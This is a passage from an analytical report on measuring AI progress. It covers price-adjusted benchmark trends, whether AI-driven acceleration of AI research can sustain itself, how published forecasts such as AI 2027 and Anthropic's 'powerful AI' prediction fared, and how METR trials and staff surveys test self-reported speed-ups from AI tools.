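log(price) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and *c* shows how the price changes over time at a constant score. The analysis focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond and nearly twelvefold on competition mathematics. The software-engineering estimate was also about fivefold, but its 90% interval included the possibility that the price did not fall.

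Some of the fall in price came from competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and which therefore sell for close to cost. After they also accounted for cheaper hardware, the remaining improvement was about threefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Epoch AI's older threefold estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Epoch AI measured the compute needed to train them, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

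A second pair of regressions asked how quickly scores rose, with and without an adjustment for price:

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × time

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × log(price)

On GPQA-Diamond, controlling for price reduced the yearly gain in log-odds from 1.30 to 0.68. The odds of a right answer multiplied by about 3.7 a year overall, but only by 2 at a fixed cost. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending on each run of the benchmark. The yearly gain fell less on the other two benchmarks, from 2.6 to 2.2 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 in software engineering.

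The "half" applies to 53 observations of models that offered the best score for their price. For the seven models that set outright records on GPQA-Diamond, adjusting for price made no difference to the trend. Spending may still have mattered to those records, because seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time. Across the three benchmarks, the cost of running the record-holder rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

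A fixed-cost baseline and a frontier baseline can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same lab. If a lab cuts the price of last year's performance by 90% without improving its best score, progress has been rapid for a customer with a fixed budget and zero at the frontier. If the lab instead lets its best model use 20 times as much compute per question, it may set a record while offering that customer nothing new. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities should watch the frontier, since a determined user may pay whatever it costs. To judge whether a lab's research has sped up, an analyst should check whether the gain remains at a constant cost per task.

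### Whether a faster pace can sustain itself

Davidson used METR's report to reassess each link in the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. The link from capability to labour looked much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large rise in useful labour. The link from labour to total effort looked only slightly stronger, because compute could still become the limit.

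Davidson also thinks that research effort now produces somewhat more progress than expected, because reinforcement learning made some gains easier to get. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of progress per unit of effort by more than Davidson does, because the speed-up must then have come from less research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must boost research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. Given how strongly the ECI responds to effective compute, each extra ECI point must then raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI help went from nothing to a fourfold uplift over that range, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold.

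Even the 9% estimate is too high, because it treats a self-reported gain in labour as an equal gain in total effort. With Cotra's equal weights, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles effort, or about 4% per point. But averaging over 16 points could hide a much stronger recent effect, and the calculation dates from September, before METR's report. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the effect is growing.

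*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute must both grow quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only the share of tasks grows, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work as that share grows.

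Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, and gets a return of 1.07. A return above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for the share of tasks is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together.

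### Compute bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists a shortage of it among the strongest objections to a self-sustaining acceleration. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

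How serious this is depends on how easily labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution. Cotra's formula has an elasticity of 1, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal starting weights on labour and compute, ten times as much labour raises research output only 1.8 times, and unlimited labour can't more than double it. Overall progress could then never exceed about 1.7 times its old pace.

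If AI labour doubled Anthropic's pace, an elasticity that low is wrong. But METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3x, which is well within that limit. The evidence against a strong bottleneck therefore depends on METR's central estimate being accurate.

Training compute could be a separate bottleneck, because some algorithms help only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10²³, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If that estimate is roughly right, much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress came from using a few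 old ideas at larger scale.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about estimates of the return to research: they come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have depended on more chips. Anthropic's speed-up doesn't test this, because its training compute was still growing. If gains do depend on more chips, the industry can't easily build them much faster. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

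Acceleration can also stall if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the lab's total compute needs would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little compute.

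Labs may get around these limits, for example by predicting the results of large training runs from smaller experiments or by choosing methods that need less compute. Davidson still thinks a self-sustaining acceleration may or may not happen, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

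## Forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

Published forecasts that give a number and a date are the clearest record of what people expected, because forecasters can't revise them after the scores come in, whereas an analyst who predicts a lab's pace from its inputs can still adjust the assumptions. A long series of such forecasts also shows whether a group tends to guess too low or too high.

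### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If they report 20%, their expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 0% to look confident worsens it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25.

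Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

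Four of them concerned AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
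| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress, and both would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The four results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities, but the evidence is much weaker than that because all four reflect a single trend of language models improving faster than people expected.

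The Olympiad result also involved luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the same models would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have scored almost perfectly.

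### What the tournament found beyond AI

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million tonnes from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

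Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

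The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks therefore helps little in judging their views on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers from 421 people, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. The group was very bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

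The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the gain in the median forecast, so 1 means progress was as fast as expected.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
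| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

The median forecast was very accurate on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. As with trend lines, the choice of starting point affects the result. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the SWE-bench record to 71.7%, but the organisers didn't update the survey's reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened. Measured from 71.7%, models achieved 56% of the expected gain. The RE-Bench result is also somewhat uncertain, because it covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks and later models might have scored higher.

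Forecasters explained some of their misses. On Cybench, some expected labs to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench, many reasoned that labs were training hard for the test and that scores usually climb quickly towards saturation. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and can't fully explain why the SWE-bench scores were lower than forecast.

Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth multiples of up to three, but tripling even the December figure gives only $19.2 billion.

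However, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

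In January, the AI Futures Project announced a survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and the uplift from AI tools. The questions cover the whole year, so the forecasts can't be fully scored until 2027.

### The expert panel

The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, and few were senior researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August and September 2025.

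In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

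The Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, doesn't account for timing. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year, and the solution came within a year of the survey's close. One early event doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. But it fits the benchmark results, and Murphy and colleagues had noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' predictions.

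The panel was also cautious about METR's time horizon. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer even than in METR's fit from 2019. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 131 days, the rate METR found for models since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so part of the error concerned a model that already existed.

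Expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose among the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, and rose more among the superforecasters. Even so, the median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028.

### Forecasts of acceleration itself

In METR's 2025 pilot, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

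Those probabilities moved closer together when METR asked participants to imagine AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The groups still disagreed widely about the effects of such an acceleration. Without assuming any acceleration, superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, less than a 0.5% chance. Experts gave each more than an 18% chance, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

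Nobody can score the main question yet. METR's later finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic falls short of the threefold rate, concerns one lab and doesn't span two years. Any qualifying two-year period has to start by January 2027, although very fast progress in 2028 could make up for a slower first year. The sample of eighteen people is small, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

### "AI 2027" against events

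*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so missing the scenario's dates by a year wouldn't contradict what they believed.

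The authors put many numbers into the story so that they could check it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these comparisons:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading lab worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
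| Lead of the top US lab over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each quantity, the graders estimated how fast progress was relative to the scenario. On SWE-bench, for example, the scenario predicted that scores would rise 13 points from 72%, but they rose 2.5. The graders' overall estimate, averaged across categories of prediction, was that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging across individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, where progress had mostly matched the scenario.

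Whether time horizons have grown as fast as forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the original chart contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that chart, but at 1.04 times the pace the corrected model predicted. The lower figure is the right one for judging the forecast as originally published.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also dropped some old predictions, including some compute forecasts and the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly, so the new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its section on mid-2026 had not. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading labs' security was weaker than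 in the story.

Apart from public attention to AI, the measure furthest behind the forecast was how much AI tools were speeding up research. The AI Futures Project attributed part of the gap to a starting estimate that was too high. It had written the scenario before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it later lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speedup. Progress since then had been real, but from a lower level than the group had thought.

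Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that the same measure, the acceleration due to AI, was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The scenario had AI making algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while their new estimate of 1.7 is for overall progress. If algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve roughly 2 to 2.4 times as fast. The measure went from a clear lag to a lead largely because of one new source, which suggests that people had known little about it before.

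The forecasters' own timelines lengthened during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Eli Lifland and colleagues put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was still January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

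### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Companies also make predictions, often in looser language. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy. In a blog post about them, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and described these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In the recommendations, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post's wording suggests a probability above 50%, while the wording in the recommendations is compatible with about 25%.

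In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. Greenblatt took it to mean AI that can do three kinds of work almost entirely without people: AI research, the remote part of research at most companies in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. On this reading, the prediction has failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, but estimated it at 6%.

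Greenblatt put the chance that powerful AI wouldn't arrive in time at 94%, and Anthropic put it at 50%. If it doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio will be less than 2 in Greenblatt's favour, compared with more than 8 in Anthropic's favour if it does. Because non-arrival would be only weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement, Greenblatt wanted earlier tests. Anthropic had published few, so Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to derive some, compressing the events of "AI 2027" into about 60% of the time.

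| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much larger | Does all, or nearly all, research engineering |
| February 2027 | Larger still | Does all, or nearly all, AI research |
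| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. He suggested checking the task lengths by halving METR's 50% time horizon, since work inside a lab is harder than benchmark tasks. Halving METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gives six hours, which is close to the March milestone and far ahead of Greenblatt's expectation. But the June milestone corresponds to a METR horizon of about 160 working hours, ten times the length at which METR stops trusting its measurements.

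The speed-up column is no easier to check. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is ahead of the June row. According to Lifland and colleagues' August update, Greenblatt privately put the uplift to all AI research labour at 1.7 times, and Kokotajlo put the uplift to coding at 2 times. Those figures put progress around the March row.

Greenblatt had also extended METR's older trend, which predicted a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. Mythos passed three hours in May, more than seven months early. In Redwood Research's 2026 update, Greenblatt acknowledged that Opus 4.5 had exceeded expectations and that Opus 4.6 had exceeded the revised expectations. The trend forecast was too slow, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's forecast was right.

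As of early December 2026, part of Anthropic's description of powerful AI has come true. AI systems now prove unsolved mathematical theorems, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said powerful AI would be able to do. The December milestone looks much less likely. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027, don't think it has happened yet. Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away.

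Amodei's prediction about programming has a clearer result. In March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true on time. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The prediction therefore came true up to a year late, and only if "code" means Anthropic's own code.

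This roughly matches a wider comparison by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts, from March 2025, had also underestimated progress.

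### A slowdown that hasn't arrived

Some forecasts concern the rate of progress itself. The LessWrong post that predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 had put the growth of METR's time horizon at about tenfold a year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.33 doublings a year, which is also about tenfold growth.

The forecast of a slowdown hasn't failed, because its author allowed until the end of 2027 for growth to return to a doubling every seven months. A slowdown would also take time to notice, because METR calculates a doubling time from models released over a long period, and a few months of slower growth would barely change it.

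### What escapes scoring

Benchmark questions are popular with forecasters partly because they are easy to settle, since anyone can look up the best score on 31 December. For real-world effects, someone has to choose a measure, and that measure may not capture the effect. Lifland and colleagues made their largest error on public attention to AI, but they suspect the opinion survey they chose was a poor measure, because it showed no change even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

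The choice of measure can change whether a forecast looks accurate. On METR's benchmark, the corrected "AI 2027" forecast was almost exactly on pace. Naam compared the original scenario with records of real work and found that, at 80% success, its predicted task lengths were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible requests from employees may explain part of that gap, but an accurate forecast of benchmark scores can still lead to badly wrong conclusions about useful work.

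In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague prediction is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it's unlikely. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, made broad claims that are hard to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade.

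A hit rate is also hard to interpret without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That would be an excellent record for predictions made with 50% confidence, but would show serious overconfidence if they were made with 90% confidence. The totals also don't show whether the misses came from expecting too much progress or too little.

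Conditions can also make a forecast harder to prove wrong. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but if governments or labs slow development, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the dates were right.

Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that AI will take a long time to change the economy. In the AI Digest survey, people with longer timelines forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those with shorter ones. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict.

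The low level of public concern and the short task lengths inside OpenAI and Google fit Patel's description. The revenue result doesn't, because the labs earned about twice what even a group of enthusiasts expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few industries could account for much of it, but revenue this high is hard to reconcile with customers finding the models no more useful.

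Most of the tournament's questions about the economy, including labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of American GDP, resolve in 2030, so the cautious forecasters of 2022 haven't yet been properly tested on them. A question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists also resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

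## Reported speed-ups tested against experiments and output

Forecasters found the research speed-up from AI tools one of the hardest things to grade. Most of the evidence comes from users' own reports, and a controlled experiment in early 2025 found that users could be wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Between February and October 2026, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 2 times to about 12.

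| Month | Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff from research teams | About 4 |
| October | The most capable internal model | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | About 12 on average |

The February answers ranged from 1.3 to 8. If one person gave the 8, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2.

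The March poll asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Todd reports the result as a geometric mean, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports it as the median respondent's estimate. Anthropic thinks a large uplift is plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

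*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the October figure came from informal polls about how much faster staff were at their own work. METR called it very loose evidence. The three polls asked different groups different questions, so the rise from 2 to 12 doesn't show that uplift grew sixfold.

Months earlier, METR had criticised an internal Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

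Answers like these can also change when people discuss them. Todd describes a survey in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall after further discussion.

### Faster work and more valuable work

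Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a best guess for the uplift from Mythos of about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering, with low confidence in both figures. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of the disagreement is about what the number measures. Greenblatt's figure covers everything employees do, including thinking and meetings. An employee might instead estimate how long last week's work would have taken without AI, which can give a much larger speed-up.

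Suppose an engineer used to finish one important feature in a 40-hour week. With AI, the feature takes 30 hours, and the engineer spends the other 10 building a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 140 hours, so the engineer reports a speed-up of 3.5. But if the dashboard is worth 40% as much as the feature, the week produced 1.4 times as much value as before.

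For a report published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median reported speed-up was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. Two of those questions were how long it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to replace them.

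Anthropic worded its March poll to exclude work like the dashboard, but METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may have included it anyway.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had given values of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't match METR's sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information for METR to judge.

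The survey has weaknesses of its own. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other participants came from its staff's networks. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about METR's earlier experiment may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

METR ran that experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on their own projects for $150 an hour and described each task before starting it. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

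In workplace data, developers often choose when to use AI, and they may save it for easy tasks that would have been quick anyway. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI spreads easy and hard tasks across both conditions, so a difference in average time is evidence of AI's effect.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken about 48, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

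If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error as participants in the trial, their reported uplift of 4 would shrink to about 2.7. That is still well above Greenblatt's 1.55, so the trial alone can't justify the lower figure. To accept 1.55, a reader must also believe that the error is larger at Anthropic or that much of the extra work has little value.

The trial provides little evidence about how useful today's tools are, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker and some of the developers had little experience with AI. It is still useful as evidence about self-reports. Respondents to the May survey estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when METR measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's developers were different groups doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR notes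 that surveys have generally shown larger gains than field experiments.

### Why the second trial was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The table compares the results with those of the first trial.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
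| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial's estimates suggest that the returning developers had gone from losing time with AI to saving it, although both intervals include zero. In February 2026, METR reported that the new data were an unreliable guide to how much AI helped. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

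An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to one hour each and the other six to nine hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 58, a saving of 42%. If the developer withholds the first four tasks, the experiment measures only the other six and finds a saving of 10%.

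METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up from AI are probably too low, though it doesn't know by how much. Some developers were unwilling to work without AI, and METR probably made more of them unwilling when it cut the pay to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some were also less likely to finish a task once METR had told them to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

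The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools make them faster, because the first group had also thought that AI was helping. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

A shorter and better-paid experiment might persuade more developers to work without AI. METR is also considering fixed tasks, which developers couldn't withhold, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning developers this way would stop them from picking tasks but might make AI enthusiasts even less willing to join.

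### What eight times as much code implies

Records of output don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere on the same page it gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

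METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much research that code represents. The simplest version of the argument treats coding and all other work as two inputs to research. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output rises by a factor *M* while other work stays the same, then

researcher uplift = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This uplift applies to researchers, so the overall pace of progress would rise by less.

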